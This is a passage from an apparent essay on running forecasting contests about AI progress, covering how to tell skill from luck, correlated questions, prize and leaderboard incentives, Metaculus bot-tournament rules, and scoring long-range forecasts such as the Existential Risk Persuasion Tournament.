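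Some of the forecasting skill was probably real. Three teams beat the baseline in all twelve rounds, which a team tossing a coin each round would manage once in 4,096 attempts. But the gains were tiny. The best team scored 0.1565 against the baseline's 0.16, where lower is better. Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, explains how his entry came eighth with 0.1573. Shares usually swing more than funds, so they finish in the top or bottom fifth more often, and he mostly used these past frequencies as his forecasts. This also helps explain why good forecasts earned so little. An investor who knows only that a share will probably finish near one end of the ranking can't tell whether to buy it or bet against it.

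The organisers think teams could have made better use of their forecasts. They rebuilt the portfolios of the ten best forecasters with a model of risk, which raised the average risk-adjusted return from 0.23 to 0.87. But the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50, and the organisers picked the ten after seeing the results.

The investment results show little consistency. Only four teams beat the baseline in nine or more rounds, while coin tossing would have produced about twelve. The ranking also partly reflects persistence, since only 26 teams made a new submission in every round and 39 submitted only once.

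### Could equally good investors have produced these results?

A few M6 portfolios returned about 30% in a year when the baseline returned 0.5%. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether such results could occur if every team had the same expected risk-adjusted return. His test does not cover the probability forecasts.

The standard test combines the differences between teams' results into one number, adjusting for how much each team's returns vary and how closely the teams' returns move together. If all teams are equally good and the record is long, that number follows a chi-squared distribution. A value far out in the upper tail is evidence that some teams are better than others.

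M6's record was much too short for this test. Its designers had demonstrated it on 18 portfolios over eight years, whereas M6 had 163 teams and about 240 trading days. With that many teams, the test requires estimating more than 13,000 correlations between pairs. With so few days, some combinations of the teams' returns will look almost constant by chance. The test divides by this apparent variation, so ordinary differences between teams look enormous. Even in the simplest version, which compares average returns and assumes returns are normally distributed, the test statistic would average about 510 if all the teams were equally good, far above the usual significance threshold of 193.

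Staněk simulated contests between equally good teams to see how often the test wrongly found a difference. A sound test should do so 5% of the time.

| Teams | Standard threshold | Bootstrap threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 89.8% | 7.5% |
| 163 | 100% | 5.5% |

The bootstrap in the last column replaces the theoretical distribution with one made from the contest's own data. For each team and round, it either keeps the portfolio or reverses every position, with equal probability, so that a bet on a rise becomes a bet on a fall when reversed. Every team in the simulated contest therefore has an expected return of zero, but the number of teams, the number of days and the market's movements stay the same. The bootstrap calculates the test statistic for 1,000 such contests. The real contest's statistic can be compared fairly with these because the same distortion affects them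 all.

Staněk applied this test to the real portfolios, counting 14 teams that had copied the baseline as one, and got a p-value of 0.926. This means that about 93% of the imitation contests, in which nobody had any skill, produced a test statistic at least as large as the real one. The spread of investment results in M6 is therefore compatible with all teams having the same expected performance.

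The teams may still have differed in skill. In another simulation, Staněk put one skilled investor among 162 who chose at random. The skilled investor's expected risk-adjusted return was almost double the market's, yet this investor finished in the top ten only 14.6% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a random portfolio. M6 could have included a few such investors without the test detecting them. The organisers themselves would have liked the contest to last two to five years.

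### Comparing two forecasters

To compare two methods, an organiser should subtract one error from the other on each question and then average the differences. This removes much of the luck that affects both, because a surprising outcome usually hurts both forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d / √(V / n)

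Here d is the average difference, n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of the differences, adjusted if successive differences are correlated. A result above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level when n is large.

The rolling test on the gaps between METR's record-setting models is a small example. In its five rows, the error from forecasting with the average gap was smaller than the error from repeating the last gap by 12, 19, 9, 20 and 30 days. The mean difference is 18 days and the standard error is 3.6, so the ratio is 4.9, above the threshold of 2.8 for five pairs. Treating the two sets of errors as unrelated would have given a ratio of only 1.8. But the series' starting date of June 2024 was chosen with hindsight, and no significance test can correct for that.

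When forecasts overlap, their errors tend to move together. If someone forecasts a year ahead every month, for example, neighbouring forecasts share eleven months of events. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the Diebold–Mariano test gets worse at detecting real differences in accuracy as this dependence grows. Past a certain point, it also finds differences that don't exist.

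For probabilities, MacKay derives a useful shortcut. If two people forecast q and r for an event and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the gap between their Brier scores is

(q − r)(q + r − 2o)

Only the outcome o is uncertain, and its standard deviation is at most one half, so the standard deviation of the gap is at most the difference between the two people's probabilities, q and r. Over N independent questions, the average gap has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the root-mean-square difference between their probabilities. If they typically differ by 10 percentage points, a gap of 0.02 over 100 questions is at least two standard deviations, which is reasonable evidence that one person is better.

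### Comparing everyone with everyone

With 163 entrants, there are 13,203 possible pairs. If all the entrants were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 660 false discoveries. To reduce these, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions* (2024) describes this correction as conservative. An organiser can make it less severe by comparing each entrant only with the baseline, which takes 163 tests.

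Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005), in *The M3 Competition*, used a method called multiple comparisons with the best. It ranks the methods on every series, averages each one's ranks and puts an interval around each average. Any method whose interval overlaps the top method's could be just as good. By the usual formula, with M3's 24 methods and 3,003 series, average ranks have to differ by only about 0.7 of a place for the intervals not to overlap. With 24 entrants and 40 independent questions, they would have to differ by almost six places.

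The analysis found that some methods in M3 really were better than others and that complexity was unrelated to accuracy, but that the advantage of combining forecasts was "not proven". Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, objected that the test of combining used the best component method as its benchmark, which forecasters can rarely identify beforehand. The combination's error was 4.7% lower than the typical component's, and 30 earlier comparisons had found an average reduction of 12.5%.

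Armstrong was right that researchers had used the test to answer a question few forecasters face. He went too far in concluding that they should never report significance tests, because without some check on luck, M6's 30% returns would look like clear proof of skill. But he also recommended reporting the size of each difference with a confidence interval, which provides that check and shows whether the difference is large enough to matter.

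A contest can favour lucky entrants even when its scoring rule is proper. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 people forecasting 100 events, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with a typical error of 20 points 92% of the time. Yet the overall winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate people varied more, and there were so many of them that a few scored higher because their errors happened to be towards the actual outcomes.

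The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best forecasters less accurate. He also assumed forecasters' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make similar errors. The simulation is still a good reason not to judge forecasters by a single contest.

Skill should persist from one contest to the next. Vilar cites a study of 2,132 American investment funds in which fewer than 1% stayed in the top half for five years running, though at least 3% would have done so by luck alone. Aldous quotes the opposite result for forecasters of world events, whose top performers stayed highly accurate for two more years. The researchers had put them into elite teams, which may have improved their accuracy, but those two years are still much better evidence of skill than one victory.

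### Why 40 AI questions may be worth three

Suppose a contest asks whether AI systems will pass each of 400 thresholds by December. An optimist gives every threshold a 60% chance of being passed, and a pessimist gives every threshold 40%. A strong new model has an even chance of coming out. If it does, each threshold has a 77% chance of being passed, and if it doesn't, each has a 23% chance. Each threshold's overall chance is therefore 50%, so the two forecasters are equally good.

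If the model is released, the optimist's Brier score will be better by about 0.11, and if it isn't, the pessimist's will be better by about the same amount. The contest tests little more than whether one model is released, and adding another 400 questions would not change that. MacKay's formula would make either lead look too large to be luck, because it assumes the questions are independent and gives a standard deviation of 0.01.

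The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence as the correlated ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between the score differences on any two of them. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/n for n independent differences that each have variance σ². Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the example, ρ is 0.29.

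| Correlation (ρ) | 40 questions are worth | 400 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 28.8 | 80.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Adding questions can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.3, 40 questions would never be enough to tell a forecaster who always says 50% from one who always says 60% with confidence. Even if all 40 events happened, the gap between their scores would be 0.09, which is less than two standard deviations (0.11).

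The formula assumes that all questions have equal weight and variance, and that every pair has the same correlation. Real questions form clusters, so two programming benchmarks will move together more than a benchmark and an employment figure. The correlation also depends on which forecasters we compare. It is high for an optimist and a pessimist, but much lower for two people who agree about the overall pace and disagree about which company will lead.

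### More rounds or more questions?

Spreading questions over several rounds helps far more than adding questions to one round. Suppose questions in the same round have a correlation of 0.3 and different rounds are independent. Forty questions in one round are then worth 3.1 independent questions, four rounds of ten are worth 10.8, and ten rounds of four are worth 21. Rounds will not be fully independent, because AI may progress faster than expected for years. If questions in different rounds have a correlation of 0.1, ten rounds of four are worth only about 7 independent questions, which is still more than twice as many as one round of forty.

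Questions with different causes help for the same reason, so a contest gains more from adding questions about regulation or employment than from adding another programming test. Another remedy is to ask about relative performance, as M6 did by having entrants forecast how assets would rank against each other. Each fifth of the ranking always contains exactly 20 assets, so a general rise or fall in the market largely cancels out. An AI contest could similarly ask which developer's model will score highest, or which benchmark will improve most. These questions would be less correlated, but they can only supplement the others because they wouldn't test forecasts of the overall pace of progress.

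Rounds should also cover different conditions. *The M6 forecasting competition* points out that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, far outperformed the American stock market from 1965 to 2002 but not from 2003 to 2022. Similarly, someone who forecasts AI well while a trend holds may do badly once it breaks.

### Estimating the correlation

The 0.3 used here is an illustration, and an organiser would need to estimate ρ from results. One round is not enough, because a shared surprise that favours one entrant on every question looks exactly like skill. With several rounds, the organiser can compare how much the score differences vary within rounds with how much the rounds' averages vary:

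ρ = B / (B + W), where B = A − W/n

W is the variance within rounds, A is the variance of the rounds' averages, and n is now the number of questions per round. If W is 0.010, A is 0.005 and each round has ten questions, then B is 0.004 and ρ is 0.29.

This estimate is very rough when there are few rounds. With five rounds, the data in this example would be compatible with any ρ from about 0.07 to 0.8. Results from earlier contests with similar questions would narrow the range. Economists have the same difficulty comparing forecasters across countries, because a global financial crisis upsets forecasts for many countries at once. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops tests that allow for such common shocks.

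The organiser can also avoid estimating ρ by treating each round's average as a single observation, because the variation between these averages already includes the effect of any correlation within rounds. This method assumes that the rounds are independent of each other, so the intervals are too narrow if one long surge in AI progress affects them all.

### Publishing a ranking with its uncertainty

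Suppose a contest has six rounds. Entrant A's Brier score is better than the baseline's by 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.03, where a negative number means A's score was worse. Entrant B's is better by 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

| | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A over the baseline | 0.015 | −0.011 to 0.041 |
| B over the baseline | 0.010 | 0.003 to 0.017 |
| A over B | 0.005 | −0.019 to 0.029 |

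A ranks first, but only B has shown convincingly that it can beat the baseline. A plain list of average scores would hide this.

The ranks need a range too. To estimate it, the organiser can draw six rounds at random from the six, allowing repeats, rank the entrants on that sample, and repeat this thousands of times. The draw must use whole rounds, because drawing single questions would treat questions in the same round as independent. In the example, A finishes ahead of B in about 70% of the samples. The organiser can publish the range of places that each entrant occupies in 90% of the samples, though with only six rounds these ranges will be somewhat too narrow.

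MacKay judged that he could rank the leading forecasters in his World Cup contest only to within three to five places either way. The results of football matches are far less correlated than the answers to questions about AI, so the organiser of an AI contest should expect wider ranges. The organiser should also publish every entrant's score for each round, so that readers can see whether a lead came from a single model release.

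## Prizes, leaderboards and entry rules

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Most contests reward rank instead, and a different forecast can improve the chance of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event, two forecasters and one prize. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and expects her rival to say 90%. If both are honest, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of the prize rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets only slightly worse, from 0.16 to 0.18.

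Real entrants do this too. Andrew Landgraf, who in 2017 won Kaggle's yearly contest to predict American college basketball games, said he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the organiser, because the forecasts are no longer honest and the entrant has spent effort on studying rivals.

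In 2020, Metaculus launched a tournament on AI progress with about 30 questions per round and prizes for the top five. It correctly told entrants that reporting their true beliefs would maximize their expected score, but doing so would not necessarily maximize their chance of a prize. An average forecaster could have improved that chance by answering as though every AI benchmark would rise unusually fast, because those forecasts would tend to be right or wrong together.

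Sempere notes that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding questions never quite guarantees honesty, because a forecaster who is far better than the rest can improve her chance of winning by moving her forecasts towards theirs. Suppose she knows that each of 12 independent events has a 90% chance, and her only rival always says 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when at least nine events happen, which has a 97.4% chance. If she reports 70%, she needs only eight, and her chance of winning rises to 99.6%, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. With 32 events, she would win 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly, so this kind of hedging matters less in practice than gambling by people who are behind.

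Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will stay roughly honest if both think they could win and neither is sure what the other will forecast. Showing the standings makes these conditions less likely to hold. For the last few World Cup games, MacKay submitted much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and found that his submissions nearly matched the bookmakers' odds his rival was copying.

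### Reaching the top of M6 without skill

M6 paid the five best investment teams over the year and the three best in each quarter, and it published the ranking during the contest. Staněk worked out how a team that could not predict returns should behave if it cared only about coming first. About three quarters of the positions in M6 were bets that prices would rise, so a team that bet on falls would get very different results from its rivals. His strategy starts with mostly bets on falls. A team that is then leading or close behind switches to bets on rises, so that it gains whenever its rivals do. A team far behind bets on falls again, since it can only catch up when the leader does badly.

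The table gives results from his simulated contests, with returns on the scale of M6's leaderboard.

| Strategy | Chance of first place | Expected risk-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Equal amounts of all 100 assets | 0.1% | 6.4 |
| Skilled investor | 1.5% | 11.8 |
| No skill, but adjusts to the ranking | 1.9% | −6.8 |

The tactical team had the best chance of winning despite having the worst expected return, and it was also much more likely to finish near the bottom. When Staněk repeated the exercise with M6's actual prices and portfolios, the chance of first place rose to 5.9%. The tactic also had a slightly higher return than a typical team in that version (−1.4 against −2.5), probably because prices did poorly that year, so the earlier simulation better isolates the effect of tactics.

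The real rankings fit this account. Teams that bet on falls more than the median team took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. They were also over-represented at the bottom. This doesn't prove that anyone used the tactic deliberately, because a team that expected prices to fall would also have finished near the top or bottom.

### Leaderboards and variable entries

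Kolassa argues that leaderboards encourage the same kind of gamble, probably without entrants noticing. Few people care whether they finish 20th or 50th, so entrants lose little by submitting a highly variable forecast, which might reach the top ten. Suppose an entrant needs to beat their expected score by 2 points. If their score has a standard deviation of 1 point, they have a 2.3% chance of doing so. A method that scores half a point worse on average but has a standard deviation of 2 points raises that chance to 10.6%.

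Kolassa credits this point to Shaohui Ma and Robert Fildes, who ran the M5 winner's code on five successive four-week periods in their 2021 commentary, *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*. The code's error was 0.52 in the period that decided the contest and ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 in the others. They also tested a steadier method, which forecast each shop's sales by department and then divided them among products. It beat the winner's method in every period except the one that decided the contest. They chose this method after the contest, which may make it look better than it is, but the variation in the winner's error supports their view that the final ranking was "somewhat of a lottery". They recommend scoring forecasts over several successive periods.

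Other evidence favours leaderboards. In *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions* (2011), George Athanasopoulos and Rob Hyndman found that feedback significantly improved accuracy in an online contest where entrants saw their scores at once and could revise their forecasts. The two findings are compatible, since feedback can help most entrants correct mistakes while the top places still go to variable methods.

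An organiser can keep most of the benefit by telling entrants their own errors after each round and withholding the ranking until the last round has closed. The organiser should also hide rivals' forecasts until then, because entrants could use them to work out the ranking. Having several rounds is not enough, since M6 had twelve and its public ranking made Staněk's tactic possible. MacKay's stricter remedy is to have everyone submit all their forecasts in advance, so that there are no standings to react to. This would not stop the exaggeration in Witkowski and colleagues' example, and it would prevent entrants in a year-long AI contest from responding to news.

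### Lotteries and payment by score

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy unless chance plays a part in choosing the winner. They therefore propose a lottery in which

chance of winning = (1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

Here n is the number of entrants and the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%. The drawback is that skill hardly affects the chance of winning. With ten entrants, someone whose Brier score is 0.05 better than the others' average wins 10.5% of the time, compared with 10% for someone who only matches that average.

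Their second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of entrants, not to its square. But 40 questions are far too few, because the same forecaster would win 4.2 lotteries on average and each of the nine rivals just under 4.

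This second design also guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change an entrant's beliefs about the others, which is rarely true of questions about AI progress. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) studies contests where the questions are correlated and uses approximate truthfulness, meaning that every report worth considering is within a fixed distance of the entrant's beliefs. A single lottery for the whole contest still guarantees honesty when questions are correlated, but luck mostly determines the winner.

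Instead of holding a lottery, the organiser could divide the prize money in proportion to each entrant's chance of winning. With $50,000 and 100 entrants, each would get about $500, and a Brier score 0.05 better than the others' average would earn an extra $25. This rewards honesty but is unlikely to attract many people. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a single large prize gets more publicity and costs less to administer.

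### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus runs a $50,000 contest for AI forecasting systems, or bots, three times a year. Its *Scores FAQ* describes the payout rule, a compromise between paying by score and paying by rank. An entrant's peer score on a question is 100 times the difference between their logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's, and higher is better. Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores, squares the total and divides the money in proportion to the squares. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Three entrants with totals of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 would earn 64%, 29% and 7% of the prize money.

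Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that paying forecasters in proportion to their total scores gave everyone a very small share. Under the previous system, the best forecaster took an average of 41% of the prize money in past tournaments. Squaring the total scores before dividing the money would have reduced this to 21%, and the top ten together would have received 73%.

Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. The condition matters because the expected square of a total equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so taking risks still raises the expected prize. If an entrant averages 20 points per question with a standard deviation of 30, roughly the record of the bot that won in spring 2026, the variance adds 6% to the expected square with 40 independent questions and only 0.6% with 400. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3,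 the variance adds 71% with 40 questions and 68% with 400, so extra questions hardly help. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight, which is sensible in a contest on many subjects, but in a contest only about AI, nearly every question might need less weight. An organiser with a few dozen AI questions would do better to pay modest sums based on score and award titles only after several rounds.

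### Code, hypotheses and open forecasts

Ma and Fildes could test the M5 winner's method on other periods because the winner had to share his code, and Staněk could study tactics because the M6 portfolios were public. These are good reasons to require both practices of entrants. Metaculus requires less. According to its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the spring 2026 rules required bots to post their reasoning with each forecast. Their makers had to let Metaculus inspect the code, but could share a description publicly instead of the code itself, and outsiders can't rerun a bot from a description. The winning bot was not open source, and Metaculus passed on its maker's account without endorsing any part of that account as the reason for the bot's success.

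The organiser of an AI contest should rerun the winners' code before paying prizes, as M5's organisers did. The rerun should use the news articles and data that each system had when it made its forecast. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the organiser should run the code several times and check that the submitted forecast falls within the range of results.

The organisers of an AI contest should register their hypotheses beforehand, as M5's organisers did, and above all how they will make comparisons, such as which bots will represent AI against people. Metaculus chooses its team of ten bots by their results on questions that its professional forecasters don't answer, then compares the bots with the professionals on a separate set of questions (99 in spring 2026). The luck that helped a bot get into the team therefore doesn't inflate the team's score in the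 comparison.

### Missing and abandoned forecasts

Two bots in the spring 2026 contest had average scores good enough for the top five, but had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks by total score and counts a skipped question as zero, so they finished 41st and 21st. Ranking by total score reduces the chance that a short lucky streak wins, but it rewards persistence as well as skill. An average of 5 points on every question gives a higher total than an average of 20 on 51 questions, so the organiser should publish both total and average scores. Because prizes are proportional to the square of the total score, someone who joins halfway through can expect half the points but only a quarter of the prize they would have earned by starting on time.

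A skipped question scores zero, which is also the average rival's score, so a weak forecaster gains by skipping hard questions. An AI contest would do better to fill each gap with the official baseline's forecast. Skipping would then bring no advantage, since anyone can copy the baseline. Metaculus's 2020–21 tournament was stricter and denied a prize to anyone who missed a single question in the round. That stops people from answering only the easy questions, but one oversight could deny the best forecaster a prize.

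If someone drops out of a contest, their last forecast on each open question should stand and their name should stay in the results. People who are losing are probably more likely to leave, so removing them would make the field look weaker or stronger than it was at the start, depending on the comparison.

### Human panels and changing models

A panel of people needs its own rule for absences. Suppose five members put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, for a median of 30%. If the two lowest forecasters miss the next round, the median rises to 60% even though nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus leaves absent members out of its team forecasts. A panel that answers the same question repeatedly should carry forward each member's last forecast for a stated period and require a minimum number of new answers.

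In its general rules, Metaculus (2025) allows people to use AI tools if the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. A contest between people and AI systems should ask panel members to record such use, or it may partly compare AI systems with each other. The same rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once. This matters especially when questions are correlated, because someone with two accounts could submit optimistic forecasts from one and pessimistic forecasts from the other, and one of the two would probably do well.

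The problem with bots is that they can change overnight. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the first four Metaculus contests, the biggest difference between bots was whether they used a leading model. Metaculus announced that makers could improve their bots during the summer 2026 contest. Its 2024 rules also allowed updates, but makers could not preview a bot's answers to open or upcoming questions and then adjust it. They could test it on closed questions, and prize-winners had to describe significant changes.

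Those are good rules for finding out which team builds the best bot, but they don't measure how well any particular model forecasts. To measure that, Metaculus runs its own bots, each using a different model with nearly the same prompt. An organiser who wants to compare models should treat a new model as a new entrant, starting from zero, and keep the old one running so that both answer the same questions. If the developer withdraws the old model, the rule for missing forecasts applies.

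Funding can also affect which models take part. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits for bot makers to use their models. Before the summer contest, Metaculus expected to ask entrants to use fewer OpenAI credits because these had run out faster. The organiser should publish who paid for each entry.

### Inside knowledge and forecasts that change the outcome

One question in the spring 2026 contest was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Some OpenAI employees must have been much better informed about this than anyone outside the company. Metaculus's general rules bar its own staff, the staff of its partners and their households, but have no clause on inside knowledge.

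Organisers who only want the most accurate forecast have a reason to welcome insiders. But insiders' results mostly measure their access to information, which is a problem if the aim is to find out who forecasts well. Insiders may also be able to affect the outcome. A company is unlikely to delay a model for a share of $50,000, but an employee might influence which of two test results it publishes. Requiring insiders to disclose their employer and scoring them separately would not remove the incentive to do this. They should therefore win no prizes or ranking points on questions about their own organisation's results. The same rule should cover bots that a developer runs using its own internal information.

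Published forecasts can change what developers do, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the median entrant gives a 60% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a power grid next year. In response, developers tighten their safeguards, and no attack happens. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and a 10% forecast gets a better score of 0.01, although 60% may have been the better estimate of the danger when it was made. A forecast that a rival will soon reach a METR time horizon of 100 hours could also make developers work faster. It is hard to measure how often this happens because nobody can observe what developers would have done without the forecast.

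Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions to prevent copying. On questions that resolve within a few months, an organiser could hide all forecasts until the outcome is known, which would also prevent them from influencing it. But then nobody could act on a warning in time. For questions meant to guide decisions, the organiser could instead ask for the chance of an attack if developers keep their current safeguards, and void the question if the safeguards change. Forecasts that prompted developers to change their safeguards would then go unscored.

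## Judging forecasts that will not resolve for years

The most important AI forecasts, such as when AI will be able to do most jobs or whether it will cause a catastrophe, may take decades to resolve and concern events that can happen only once. The M-competitions tested forecasts from one hour to six years ahead. According to MOFC, one of M1's main conclusions was that a method's accuracy depends on how far ahead it forecasts. A method that does well one year ahead could therefore do badly twenty years ahead.

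People's track records have the same limitation. Superforecasters are people who placed near the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, especially one that ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that tournament's questions were generally about events a month to a year ahead, and each had to have a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. A question about human extinction by 2100 falls outside both ranges.

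Vague wording can make it impossible to tell whether an old forecast came true, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains, so studying old forecasts may not spare us the wait for new ones to resolve. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

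In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set out to collect precise long-range forecasts that it could score later. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

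By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
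| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change.

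Individual participants did not beat a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the forecast of no change, but it did not beat the extrapolation.

The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about risks by 2100. Luck may have hidden a weak relationship. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably with 169 people. Even a clear correlation with beliefs wouldn't show whether people who are accurate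 over two years are also accurate over thirty. The Institute plans to test that by comparing scores from 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Forecasts of tiny probabilities also depend on how the organiser asks for them. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, a reader pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the question format had probably affected tournament participants less. Scores would soon expose such errors on questions that resolve quickly, but there are no scores to correct forecasts of extinction.

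### Political forecasts after 25 years

One set of precise long-range forecasts has already resolved. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to national borders, including secessions, over the same periods. Forecasters counted as specialists if the topic was central to their professional work.

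The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score for forecasting the true frequency of change for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Changes that happened | Base rate | No change | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
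| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse with the horizon partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder. Comparing forecasters with the base rate allows for this. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was still half the base rate's (lower is better). On borders, forecasters' scores were about 64% of the base rate's at ten years and 88% at 25, so most of their advantage had gone. Specialist knowledge of borders did not help at any horizon.

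The nuclear result shows that skilled long-range forecasting is possible, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the last two count twice because both groups forecast them. In testing for significance, the researchers treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, although most countries appear six times. They also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, suggests that the good results came from a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

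Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend in these scores and projected that nuclear specialists forecasting a hundred years ahead would still beat someone who always says 50%. That is easy to do, since a forecast of no change did it at every horizon in the study. The more worrying result for AI is that skill lasted on nuclear questions, where the forecasters understood the causes well, but faded on borders, where they understood them less. Nobody has yet shown which of the two topics AI resembles more.

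### Milestones with stated conditional probabilities

An organiser who can't wait 25 years can ask about events along the way. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who each give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other gives 90% for survival and 20% for the bomb. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006. The first person was badly wrong about survival and right about the programme, and the reverse was true of the second. An organiser who asked only for the overall forecast would have seen 18% from both and missed this difference.

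The same approach can connect a distant claim about AI to a milestone that can be checked soon. Suppose the claim is that AI will be able to do most economically valuable work by 2040, and the milestone is a METR time horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027.

| | Chance of the milestone | Claim, if the milestone is reached | Claim, if it is missed | Claim overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
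| Sceptic | 60% | 15% | 5% | 11% |

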